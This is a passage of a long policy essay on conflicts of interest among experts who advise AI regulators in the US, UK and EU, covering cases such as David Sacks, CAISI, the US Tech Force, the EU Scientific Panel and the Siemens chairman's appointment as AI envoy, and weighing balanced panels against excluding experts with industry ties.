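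The 130-day limit caused a separate dispute. By 17 September 2025, when the eight members of Congress wrote to Sacks, the administration had been in office for 167 working days. Craft said Sacks was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, but nobody had published a count of his days. The limit matters because the law is more lenient with special government employees on the assumption that they will not stay long.

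Sacks left the post in March 2026. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he had used up his 130 days, though not consecutively. Over 14 months, that is about two days a week.

David Sacks now co-chairs the President's science council, which is also unpaid, and in September 2026 CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI. When the government decided in 2026 to put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Sacks was among those competing to influence the president, according to Transformer. CAISI had run tests days earlier, but its results seem to have had little influence. Two senior executives at Craft, Sacks' venture capital firm, are also directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation, according to a Utah company filing cited in *Innovation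 Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (Hashim, 2026).

### The NIST consortium and CAISI's call for experts

Outside help at NIST has mostly been technical. In February 2024 the agency launched what is now called the NIST AI Consortium, with more than 200 member organisations, including the leading developers, universities and campaign groups. Members signed research agreements and offered staff time, data and tools to help NIST develop guidelines for testing AI.

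The members had little control over the work they volunteered for. In March 2025, after the change of administration, Wired reported that NIST had sent them a revised agreement, removing mentions of AI safety and fairness and asking for work on reducing "ideological bias". A university that had lent researchers to study discrimination by AI systems could either accept the new priorities or leave.

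The consortium's present role is uncertain. It rests on these agreements rather than a law of its own. According to congress.wiki, an unofficial bill tracker, Senator Todd Young introduced a bill in February 2026 that would create a stakeholder consortium by statute and set security rules for temporary fellows from outside government. CAISI also works with individual companies, as it did with Scale AI.

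On 19 December 2025, CAISI used NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* to invite software engineers, AI researchers, biologists and cybersecurity experts to fill in a short form. They could take part through routes such as federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits. The work included attacking AI agents to find their weaknesses and checking whether benchmarks are statistically sound. CAISI also wanted people who could assess the abilities and political bias of foreign models.

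The invitation does not mention conflicts of interest, and the rules on them depend on the expert's arrangement with CAISI. A biologist whom CAISI hires must obey section 208. If her non-profit collaborates with CAISI instead, she can do similar work without being subject to that section. CAISI would have to write any restrictions into the collaboration agreement.

Experts who help CAISI also can't count on the public seeing the results. According to Transformer, in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed details of testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation. People who volunteer because they are worried about AI may be less willing to help if their findings go only to a government that can ignore them.

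### Tech Force and employees on leave

The Trump administration has also borrowed technologists from companies on a larger scale. It launched the US Tech Force in December 2025, after pushing more than 20,000 technologists out of government that year. Most recruits are early-career engineers. The program is also recruiting more than 100 managers from partner companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026).

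These managers draw a government salary, so they are not volunteers. But they can take one or two years of unpaid leave from their companies and keep receiving company shares. Technology companies often pay people partly in *restricted stock units*, which are promises of shares that an employee receives on fixed dates if she still works there. Somebody due to receive 1,200 shares evenly over three years would receive 400 during one year in government.

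Another part of the criminal code, section 209, forbids anyone outside government to pay federal employees for their government work. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs Tech Force, therefore asked the Justice Department whether the shares were legal. OPM called the question an "existential challenge" for the program because nearly everyone it wanted to recruit had this kind of pay.

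The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded that the arrangement could be lawful because the company had promised the shares for earlier work and to keep the employee from leaving, and because she would also receive them on any other kind of leave. Under the conditions it attached, a company should nominate people only after making any discretionary awards of shares, so that it cannot reward someone for going into government. People on government leave also should not get better benefits, such as longer health insurance, than colleagues on comparable leave.

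The lawyers did not examine whether the managers would have conflicts of interest under section 208. OPM had asked them to assume that each manager would stay out of "any matter affecting their origin company" and would work on specific technical projects without making policy. A manager from Uber could probably avoid matters that affect Uber, but this would be much harder for a manager from OpenAI or Microsoft, because both companies sell AI and one of the program's aims is to spread it through the government.

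Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" there. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, asked why the government was replacing its own technologists with people who might still be beholden to an employer. The Justice Department's answer to such worries dates to 1961, when President Kennedy warned that overly broad ethics laws would make it needlessly hard to recruit qualified people. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, likewise wants people to move more easily between companies and government.

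The rules of Tech Force, which is not an AI regulation program, would cause particular trouble at a body like CAISI. An engineer on leave from OpenAI could not test OpenAI's models. She would probably also be barred from designing any test that every developer must face, which is the kind of work CAISI would most want her to do.

### Collin Burns's four days at CAISI

Past work for an AI company can also affect appointments to ordinary paid jobs. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. The White House removed him four days into the job, according to Transformer, which attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The Washington Post, as cited by MeriTalk, reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic.

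The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites an official who said the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing the formalities to join. The department appointed Chris Fall instead. None of these accounts mentions a breach of conflict-of-interest law. If the Post is right, Burns lost a full-time public job over a past employer, while the same administration had let Sacks keep hundreds of investments in the industry he advised on. The administration seems to have cared more about whether an expert's ties were politically acceptable than about how large they were.

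Fall resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July, and the head of NIST took over as acting director. The turnover makes it harder for CAISI to recruit outsiders, who need to know that the person who signs their agreement will still be there to use their work.

### Britain's investor-advisers

Britain has no general ban on unpaid work for the government, and ministers can appoint outside advisers without an open competition. It also has no close counterpart to section 208 for these advisers. Departments mostly manage conflicts of interest by agreeing terms with each adviser.

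The clearest example is the government's appointment of Ian Hogarth in June 2023 as chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which became AISI later that year. Hogarth was a technology entrepreneur who had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, whose models the new body would need to examine. He had also warned in the Financial Times that companies were racing towards "God-like AI" without enough attention to safety.

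The government announced that Hogarth had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation (general-purpose) models or tools to make them safe. This dealt with the most direct conflict, since he would no longer gain if Anthropic did well in the taskforce's tests. The terms did not bar all AI investments. Many start-ups build products on other companies' models, and their value also depends on how strictly the government regulates those models.

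Matt Clifford had a broader role. He co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in very young technology firms, and helped the government prepare its 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He then wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published in January 2025, agreeing to take forward its 50 recommendations. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, made him an adviser on implementing the plan, a role he left that summer. A plan to expand the whole AI industry could benefit almost any start-up that used AI, so Clifford could not have removed his conflict of interest by selling a few shares. Sacks had the same problem on a larger scale.

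AISI has used outsiders mainly for scientific advice and specialist testing. In September 2023 the taskforce set up an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, who later helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who is now CAISI's head of AI safety. It also recruited Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as research director and hired specialist organisations to help test models. AISI later hosted the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence. Bengio chaired the report, and about 100 experts contributed to it.

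The same few people advise governments in several jurisdictions. This spreads knowledge quickly, but regulators may hear the same opinions several times and mistake them for independent confirmation. The British prime minister's current AI adviser, Jade Leung, comes from inside government, where she is also chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute (AISI).

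## The view that ties are acceptable if the group is balanced

Regulators in Brussels, Washington and London all take advice from people with links to AI companies, and some officials and scientific bodies defend the practice. They think a regulator should look at the group as a whole. In their view, it can accept experts with ties if enough other members have no ties or hold opposing views, and if nobody decides a matter in which they have a direct stake.

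While the Commission was choosing the panel's members, Kai Zenner argued in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that experts' ties to industry "need not be a problem" if the panel has "a decent number of experts without such ties" and is "impartial as a group". He did not say how many would be enough. He wrote that the best people in the field often have "touchpoints with industry", such as research grants, policy work and red-teaming contracts, under which a developer pays outsiders to attack its model and find weaknesses. Zenner worked on the AI Act negotiations and heads the office of Voss, the member of the European Parliament who had counted the AI Office's staff.

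### The case from scarce expertise

Outsiders who test a model before its launch need the developer's permission, and sometimes its money, so even experts who do not work for a developer often have ties to one. A regulator that turned away everyone with a tie would have to rely on people who know the models less well. Zenner thought earlier European expert groups had this problem because they consisted of AI generalists who were "far away from advanced tech developments".

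Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, described a similar shortage to Congress in July 2026. He said that the government finds it hard to recruit anyone, and harder still to recruit people who can test models, whom he wanted to come for "tours of duty" (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, 2026). People who come on those terms usually have a career to go back to, so this solution also means accepting ties.

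The shortage is real, but it does not show that good advisers must have ties. Zenner credited much of the Code of Practice's adoption to its vice-chairs, who "brought hands-on expertise and put in countless hours". The AI Office had required them to have no interest that might affect their impartiality. If the office applied that test properly, the vice-chairs had hands-on expertise without a disqualifying tie. Zenner also reported hundreds of applicants for the Scientific Panel, whose rules barred employees of AI providers, though nobody knows how many good candidates the rules deterred.

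Older scientific institutions have made the same case. Schmidt (2006), in *Research Issues*, describes a dispute between the US National Academy of Sciences, whose committees advise the government, and the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an advocacy group. CSPI wanted to treat any financial tie to a relevant company or industry in the past five years as a conflict of interest. The academy replied that this would make it nearly impossible to recruit qualified members. Its spokesman said it asked only about current financial interests. He said past ties mattered only if they revealed a distinct bias, in which case the academy could add someone with the opposite view.

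The European Medicines Agency (2024), which evaluates drugs for the EU, likewise says in its policy on experts that "having interests is not to be confused with having a competing interest", because interests also contribute to a person's expertise. Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, objected that the agency seemed to accept a "myth" that competing interests prove expertise.

### Balance, recusal and testimony

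Balancing a committee means choosing members whose views or interests differ. According to CSPI, American law requires the academy to balance its committees and to avoid members with direct conflicts of interest unless their expertise is essential and unavailable elsewhere. Balance therefore does not replace the conflict-of-interest rules.

Recusal by topic keeps an expert on the committee but takes her out of particular discussions. The European Medicines Agency has unusually detailed rules for this. It bars current employees and shareholders of drug companies from all its work. For many other ties, the restriction depends on the type of tie, how recent it is and the expert's proposed role. Someone running a company's trial of a drug for alcohol dependence cannot help assess that drug or others for the same condition, but she can advise on cancer drugs. Most restrictions on past work last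 three years.

Sometimes the only people who understand a question have ties that would normally exclude them. The agency can then invite them as *expert witnesses*, who give written or oral evidence but take no part in the committee's discussions or conclusions. A witness who appears in person attends the meeting only while the company is present, and the company can question her too.

Having experts with ties testify but not vote helps less when nobody on the committee can check their testimony. If a witness is the only person there who has seen a certain kind of model failure, the members depend on her account whether or not she votes. This dependence is more likely at an AI regulator with few technical staff than at a drug regulator that can examine full trial data.

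### An evaluator with a past contract

Suppose a developer paid an independent evaluator to test one of its models for cyber risks. The contract ended a year ago, and the AI Office now wants her advice on a competing developer's model. The Scientific Panel's ban covers only contracts during a member's term, so officials would have to read her declaration of interests and decide for themselves whether the past contract is a conflict of interest.

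The drug agency's rules would be clearer about her case. If she had finished working on a single drug, the agency would exclude her from work on that drug for three years, but she could still join the expert group assessing a rival drug. She could not be rapporteur for the rival drug, because the restriction on that role covers every drug for the same condition. If her contract were still running, the agency would keep her out of the rival's assessment. It also treats recurring contracts as current, so the three-year period would never begin for an evaluator whom a developer hires before every launch.

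These rules would be harsher in AI than in medicine because most general-purpose models compete with one another, whereas a drug for alcohol dependence does not compete with a drug for cancer. A current contract with one developer would therefore bar an evaluator from advising on nearly every other developer's model. EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade body, has raised a similar concern about narrow specialties. It warned that excluding experts from all products for a condition could shrink the pool in fields such as gene therapy, where expertise is already limited. EFPIA's members have an interest in getting their products assessed quickly, but its point about the size of the pool is still correct.

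An AI regulator could instead let the evaluator explain her testing methods and answer questions, then have her leave before the panel discusses the rival's results. That would probably keep most of the value of her advice. The panel would still need other members who could judge whether her methods suited the rival's model.

### Why no panel is purely neutral

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, gave the balance view some of its best academic support, although she does not fully share it. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she studied the scientists who advise American regulators and argued that their work always mixes science with judgement. Regulators ask questions that the evidence cannot settle, so their advisers have to decide what to assume and how cautious to be.

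*Judgment Under Siege* (Jasanoff, 2005) illustrates this with the regulation of chemicals that might cause cancer. In the 1970s, American agencies had to estimate the risk to people of small doses from evidence on larger doses and on animals. They assumed that no dose was safe, that risk fell in a straight line as the dose fell, and that humans resembled the most sensitive test animals. Companies called these assumptions scientifically untenable. The choice between a cautious assumption and a lenient one was partly a choice between risking a ban on a harmless chemical and risking the use of a dangerous one.

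AI evaluators face the same kind of choice. An evaluator who finds no dangerous ability after a week of testing has to judge whether another month would have revealed one. Two experts without ties could disagree about that, so a regulator that excluded every expert with ties would still be choosing between judgements when it picked its panel.

*What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* offers a partial reply. Advisers can state the goal as a separate premise and offer several policies, each suited to a different goal. For example, they might tell a regulator which tests it needs if it wants to catch nearly every dangerous model, and which are enough if it cares more about avoiding delays. Elected politicians or officials then choose the goal. This is good practice and makes hidden preferences easier to spot. But the advisers must still judge how many dangerous models each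 set of tests would catch, and there is little evidence on this for AI.

Jasanoff found that advisory bodies worked best when members could negotiate technical and value questions together and remained answerable to the people their advice affected. Balance alone does not achieve this. She writes that German expert committees try to include every relevant viewpoint, and laws often specify their membership in detail. Once a committee is formed, it leaves little room for outsiders, because people assume that its members already represent all reasonable positions. British committees have relied more on the good judgement of trusted individuals, and she thinks this reliance contributed to the government's failures over "mad cow" disease in the 1990s.

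### Who decides what the sides are

Officials would need to know which way the evaluator with the past contract leans before they could balance her with another expert. She might be hard on the rival because she hopes to work for her old client again, or lenient because she wants the rival to hire her next. The contract might also have made no difference. Adding an expert with ties to the rival would offset her bias in the first case but add to it in the second.

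Experts may also take sides for reasons other than money. The Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies' Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* criticizes a committee on the future need for research on monkeys and other primates. Ten of its 13 members had used animals in their own research, and only three had expertise in the alternatives. The institute campaigns against such research, but its point does not depend on anyone having taken company money, because scientists who have built careers on a method have reasons to think it necessary.

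The United Nations balanced its new scientific panel on AI in several ways. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the 40 members include 19 women and 21 men, come from all five UN regions, with no more than two from any country, and work in fields from computer science to ethics. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, that the panel's first report concentrated on the most advanced models and catastrophic risks, and gave much less space to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. These priorities resembled the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Tucker and colleagues do object that readers cannot tell whether the panel weighed the topics or simply followed its members' interests, but they do not question the members' integrity. They work on responsible AI and may prefer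 different priorities themselves.

Officials who choose the members can also tilt a panel. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, a chapter in Primack and von Hippel's 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*, observed that officials tend to pick scientists who share their politics. Balance sometimes came from outside the committee, when opposing factions in the American government set up their own advisory groups. For instance, Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy had science advisers who shared their interest in a treaty banning nuclear tests and helped them resist its opponents. With rival groups, officials don't have to build one perfectly balanced panel, but they need twice as many experts, and the argument for accepting ties relies on experts being scarce.

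CSPI's review of 21 academy committees suggests that practice can fall far short of balance. Of 320 members, at least 56 had a recent financial tie to a relevant company or industry, and 66 had a record of taking positions that CSPI considered pro-industry. Only nine were closely aligned with environmental or public-interest groups. CSPI drew these categories itself, and members outside them may also have held strong views. Still, the gap between 66 and nine is hard to reconcile with a policy of adding an opposing voice whenever a member is biased. Officials also cannot balance ties they do not know about. POGO (2021), an American watchdog group, cites undisclosed conflicts of interest behind a $1.2 million taxpayer-funded academy report on drug pricing.

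### Whether opposite biases cancel out

Even when officials identify the sides correctly, the result depends on how many members must support a decision. Suppose ten of the Scientific Panel's 60 members always side with developers and ten always oppose them. A formal alert about a model needs 31 supporters, so the ten opponents would have to win over 21 of the other 40 members. That is just over half, so the two groups cancel out. A request for a company's internal documents needs only 20 supporters, so the opponents would have to win over ten of the other 40. That is a quarter of them, instead of the third needed if no members had fixed positions.

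Balancing a panel also cannot correct a mistake that both sides share. An engineer who builds advanced models and a campaigner who fears them may both believe that these models matter more than anything else in AI. A panel with equal numbers of each could argue about how to regulate them and never discuss the software employers use to reject job applicants.

The EU's highest court has rejected the idea that a group's collective decision makes up for one member's conflict of interest. The case concerned Hopveus, a drug for alcohol dependence that the Commission refused to authorise in 2020 after the European Medicines Agency advised against it. One of the experts the agency had consulted was running a trial of another company's drug for the same condition. The Commission and the agency argued that reaching conclusions together guaranteed the experts' impartiality, and that the challenged members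 had not led the group.

In March 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. It reasoned that any member can influence a confidential discussion, and that an outsider cannot find out how much. The manufacturer therefore did not have to prove that the expert had actually been biased, only that the company behind his trial stood to gain if a rival drug failed. The Court also found that the agency had convened the wrong kind of expert group, and it annulled the refusal, according to its *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024).

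Supporters of balance can accept this ruling and keep much of their view. The Court acknowledged that the need for the best scientific advice may justify relaxing the rules somewhat, though an agency may not admit conflicted experts without adequate restrictions just to have more of them. The case was also about one company's product. Zenner's mixed group has more to offer on a panel discussing how to test any model for cyber risks, because experts with opposing ties can check each other's claims as well as outvote each other. If one developer says that a test is impossible, an engineer who has run it for a competitor can explain how it was done.

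They can also point out that CSPI found no evidence that industry ties had altered the academy's conclusions. Merrill Goozner, who co-wrote its report, admitted this but asked whether the ties had made committees "less bold". A recommendation that members drop before publication is hard to detect, so the lack of evidence in published reports does little to show that the ties had no effect. Studies of how drug advisers vote are a better test.

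For decisions about a particular model, however, the legal risk falls on the regulator. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that AI providers could successfully challenge decisions if the panel was not objectively impartial. In the Hopveus case, the manufacturer used an expert's industry ties to overturn a decision against it, and a developer could try the same against the AI Office. Even advice that nobody has challenged may have to be redone. The European Medicines Agency's neurology experts met to advise on the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi three days before the Hopveus ruling. Soon after the ruling, the agency threw out their advice, which delayed the drug's approval, according to Citeline's *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024).

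## The view that experts with ties should be excluded

In September 2024, as the Commission prepared to choose the Scientific Panel, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) urged it to appoint nobody with a conflict of interest. ICCL quoted David Michaels, a former head of the American workplace safety agency who wrote a book about industries that pay scientists to cast doubt on the dangers of their products: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." Under the AI Act, officials are supposed to "actively manage" conflicts on the panel instead. ICCL thought this was impossible because AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly.

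In an office with few technical staff, the official who decides whether an expert's tie matters may also need that expert's help, which is a reason to judge the tie harmless. A flat ban on experts with ties would remove the official's discretion.

### How free help may influence officials

Advisers can help a company without saying anything false. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), political scientist Richard Hall and economist Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly give free research, drafting and political information to politicians who already agree with them, rather than trying to change politicians' minds. No politician has time for everything she cares about, so she makes more progress on the causes for which somebody supplies free labour.

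Hall and Deardorff were writing about the US Congress, but AI regulators are short of time too. Suppose an official wants to write strict testing rules and also wants to help factories adopt AI, but has time to do only one of them well. If a company lends her an engineer for the factory project, that project will move ahead and the testing rules will be delayed. Her opinions have not changed, and the engineer's advice may have been sound. Adding an expert with the opposite view to the factory project would not correct this, because the testing rules would still be delayed.

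But the theory applies to anyone who works for free, including a professor with no ties who helps only with problems that interest her. Excluding experts with ties would change which projects get free help, but to choose the projects itself, a regulator needs people whose work it directs.

Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, described a different problem in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court may overturn the rule if they ignore an important one. Companies therefore have good reason to send as much technical material as they can, and there is no limit on its length. Officials spend their time answering it, while groups that lack the resources to keep up drop out. Wagner called this *information capture*, which can happen even when all the material is accurate.

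The volunteers who wrote the Code of Practice had a similar problem with the comments on their drafts. They were under less pressure than the regulators in Wagner's cases, because the code was voluntary and they did not have to answer each commenter in a way that would satisfy a court. A ban on experts with ties would not have reduced the number of comments, because the experts' employers could still have sent them. It could have made the comments harder to assess if it had kept out people who could spot a bad technical argument.

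Company money may also affect which academics a regulator hears about. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which ICCL cited, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They examined AI academics at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. A company can influence a field without changing anybody's mind by funding people whose research already suits it. Those people can then hire more students and publish more, which makes them look like obvious candidates for a government panel.

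Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that almost 70% of people with new AI doctorates took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Both studies show that ties are common, but not that they change the advice academics give to governments. The Abdallas' figure may be too high for Europe, where universities rely more on public money.

### The chairman of Siemens as AI envoy

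On 3 June 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of the German industrial company Siemens, as its Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence. He is an unpaid *special adviser*, an outsider appointed to advise a Commission member, and his term runs until 31 March 2027. Special advisers work about 25 days a year on average, according to the Commission's *Role of special advisers*.

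Snabe advises the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Henna Virkkunen on how European industry can make more use of AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, he is to focus particularly on data centres, supercomputers and the supply of chips, and to write a report with recommendations. He does not enforce the AI Act and has no power over the AI Office's investigations or fines. However, Virkkunen, one of the two people he advises, is also the commissioner responsible for AI regulation.

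The Commission announced that Snabe would suspend two of his outside roles. A week later, four campaign groups listed three more roles, and shares they had found in American stock market filings, in The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026).

| Organisation | Snabe's link | What the Commission announced |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, which makes industrial technology | Chairman of the supervisory board since 2018 | He stays |
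| Google Cloud | Member of the advisory board | Suspended during his term |
| C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses | Board member, with shares worth over $4 million | Board membership suspended |
| Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power for data centres | Board member and shareholder | Nothing |
| Temasek, an investment fund with stakes in Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent and Alibaba | Board member | Nothing |

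Snabe has suspended his place on C3.ai's board, which keeps him out of the company's decisions, but he still gains if its shares rise. Bloom Energy's link to his work is just as close, because he advises on data centres and the company sells them power. He could resolve these two conflicts by selling the shares and leaving the boards, as Ian Hogarth agreed to sell his holdings in model developers before he led the British taskforce. The Siemens conflict is harder to resolve because advice on industrial AI nearly always affects the company, and Snabe would have little left to do if he stepped out of every discussion in which it had an interest.

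The timing of the appointment added to the criticism, because it came less than four weeks after the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 7 May to loosen the AI Act. According to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*, AI in factories and machinery will come under separate machinery rules unless a failure could directly endanger health or safety. Siemens was among the companies that lobbied hardest for changes to the Act, and the German government led the push for this change. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, complained that the companies that had fought the rules "now get to decide how we are going to integrate AI". Her complaint overstates an adviser's power, but Snabe does have regular access to the people who make the decisions.

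#### The Commission's defence

The Commission said it had checked for conflicts of interest before appointing Snabe and found none. It said it chose him for expertise "not immediately available to the same extent in the Commission". According to Cuomo's *The EU does not view the activities of the newly appointed special* (2026), a spokesman promised "very solid, robust, and targeted safeguards" but would not describe them, citing data protection. Some of the safeguards apply after Snabe leaves the post, when he could return to industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026).

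The spokesman mainly argued that the AI Act was already in force and that Snabe would work only on innovation, not on legislation or regulation. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement, in which it also asks him to help "ensure coherence between technological innovation and the EU's legislative framework". Innovation and regulation would be difficult to separate anyway. If Snabe reported that a safety requirement was slowing the use of AI in factories, he would be giving advice about both. The May agreement also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, so officials will still be preparing for them when he delivers his recommendations.

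#### Complaints to the Ombudsman

The four campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory, Transparency International EU, LobbyControl and The Good Lobby, asked von der Leyen to revoke the appointment because they believed Snabe could not act impartially "even with the strictest safeguards in place". They relied partly on the Commission's rules for special advisers, which require it to ensure that an adviser's outside activities do not conflict with his duties. They also relied on the EU's staff regulations, which forbid officials and special advisers to deal with a matter in which they have a personal interest "such as to impair" their independence. Someone must therefore judge whether an interest is serious enough to do so, and in Snabe's case the Commission made that judgment about its own candidate.

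Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and 40 other members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to show how it had reached that judgement. They wanted it to publish Snabe's mandate, his declaration of interests and the full conflict-of-interest assessment, according to Bertuzzi in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*. In August the Commission replied that, for privacy reasons, it could not release documents from the assessment, according to Borak (2026) in *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser*. Outsiders knew more about David Sacks's conflicts in Washington, where reporters could read his waivers and dispute them.

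The campaign groups had received no answer to their letter. On 10 September the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to reply to them, according to *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (MLex, 2026). Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory said that the appointment "undoubtedly violates the Commission's own ethics rules", as quoted in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). The inquiry did not mean that the Ombudsman agreed with him, since she had first asked the Commission only to reply to the letter.

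The case she listed in November, number 73718, goes further. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) concerns whether the Commission followed the staff regulations and its rules on special advisers when it appointed Snabe, and files the complaint under conflicts of interest and transparency. The Ombudsman can criticise the Commission and recommend changes but cannot cancel an appointment.

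The Commission's record gives some reason to doubt its assurances. In May 2020 an adviser to the EU's foreign policy chief told the Commission that she had taken a role at an energy company. The mandatory conflict check took place only in August, a month after her appointment, and only after a request for documents had alerted officials to the risk. Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, called this regrettable in *Decision in case 724/2021/AMF* but did not open an inquiry, because the contract had expired and the adviser had apparently done no work under it.

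O'Reilly examined special advisers more generally in 2016 and made ten suggestions, including checking for conflicts more proactively and using more effective "mitigating measures". She wanted the Commission to manage conflicts better, which is less than Michaels and ICCL demand. The secrecy over Snabe would fail her standard as well as theirs. Publishing the safeguards might satisfy someone who shares her view, but the campaigners would still want him removed.

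### Company access to the Code of Practice

Campaigners also think companies had too much influence over the Code, even though its 13 authors had passed an independence test. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl jointly investigated in spring 2025, using interviews and lobbying papers, and concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and "weakened the rules around advanced AI", according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

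They have better evidence of companies' access than of their influence. They found that 15 American technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, were invited to separate workshops with the Code's drafters. Campaign groups, publishers and smaller companies mostly took part in workshops by using emojis to vote for questions and comments on an online platform. A Commission spokesman denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants could engage "through the same channels". But the channels were not the same, because the AI Office had itself announced the separate workshops for model providers.

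It is harder to show that this access weakened the Code. A critic would have to find a rule that the drafters softened after a workshop and show that they did so because of what a company said there. The drafters could also have dropped a requirement because it was unworkable, or because the European Parliament's negotiators had already rejected it when negotiating the Act. The American government was also pressing the Commission over the Code at the time. Technology companies still complained that the drafts were too restrictive.

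In June 2025 the two groups filed a separate complaint with the Ombudsman about the paid consultancies that supported the authors. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the groups said the Commission had not responded to their concerns. One of the consultancies, Wavestone, agreed in 2023 to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Another, Intellera, belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. Kroet reported that the tender barred bidders with conflicting interests that might "negatively affect the contract performance", so the dispute is about whether such business links meet that description.

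The groups had a useful precedent. In 2020 the Ombudsman found that the Commission had not adequately considered conflicts of interest when it hired the investment company BlackRock to study environmental rules for banks, according to Keating's *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor*. The groups filed their complaint roughly five weeks before the Commission received the finished Code, too late to change who had sorted the comments.

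Corporate Europe Observatory, which had earlier counted the company employees on the JTC 21 committee, complained to the European Ombudsman about the AI Act's technical standards. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry (*Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025) and on 27 November 2026 asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More transparency would help outsiders see who is working for whom, but the companies' employees could stay on the committee.

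### The High-Level Expert Group

The argument that companies weaken expert texts from within predates the AI Act. In June 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members, including employees of Google and IBM. The group published ethics guidelines in April 2019. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, called the guidelines "ethics washing" in a newspaper article that month.

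Metzinger's task had been to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as the scoring of citizens by the state. He wrote that many industry representatives insisted on removing the phrase, and the published guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead. No inside account of this kind is available for the Code. However, this is one member's version of a private negotiation, and the dispute was not simply industry against everyone else, since Metzinger's partner in drafting the red lines worked for Zalando, an online clothing retailer.

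The guidelines had no legal force, and despite their softer wording, the AI Act later banned several uses of AI, including some forms of social scoring. Elected politicians who are still writing a law can restore what an expert group removes. They have less opportunity to do so with a code or a technical standard, because these fill in details after the law has passed.

### Whether enough experts without ties exist

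The main objection to exclusion is that it would leave regulators with too few people who understand the most advanced models. ICCL replied that the Commission and the member states already fund the best academics in their fields, so the Commission would "not find it difficult" to fill an excellent and impartial panel. If the Commission could not find enough impartial experts, it could put those with conflicts on the Advisory Forum instead.

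ICCL weakened this reply in the same letter by quoting Jonathan Kanter, then the US government's chief competition lawyer, who had said it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert" in several fields. If company money has spread as far through universities as ICCL believes, neutral experts should be hard to find. Both claims could be true if the problem is much worse in America than in Europe, but ICCL gave no figures for how many European experts have ties and how many don't.

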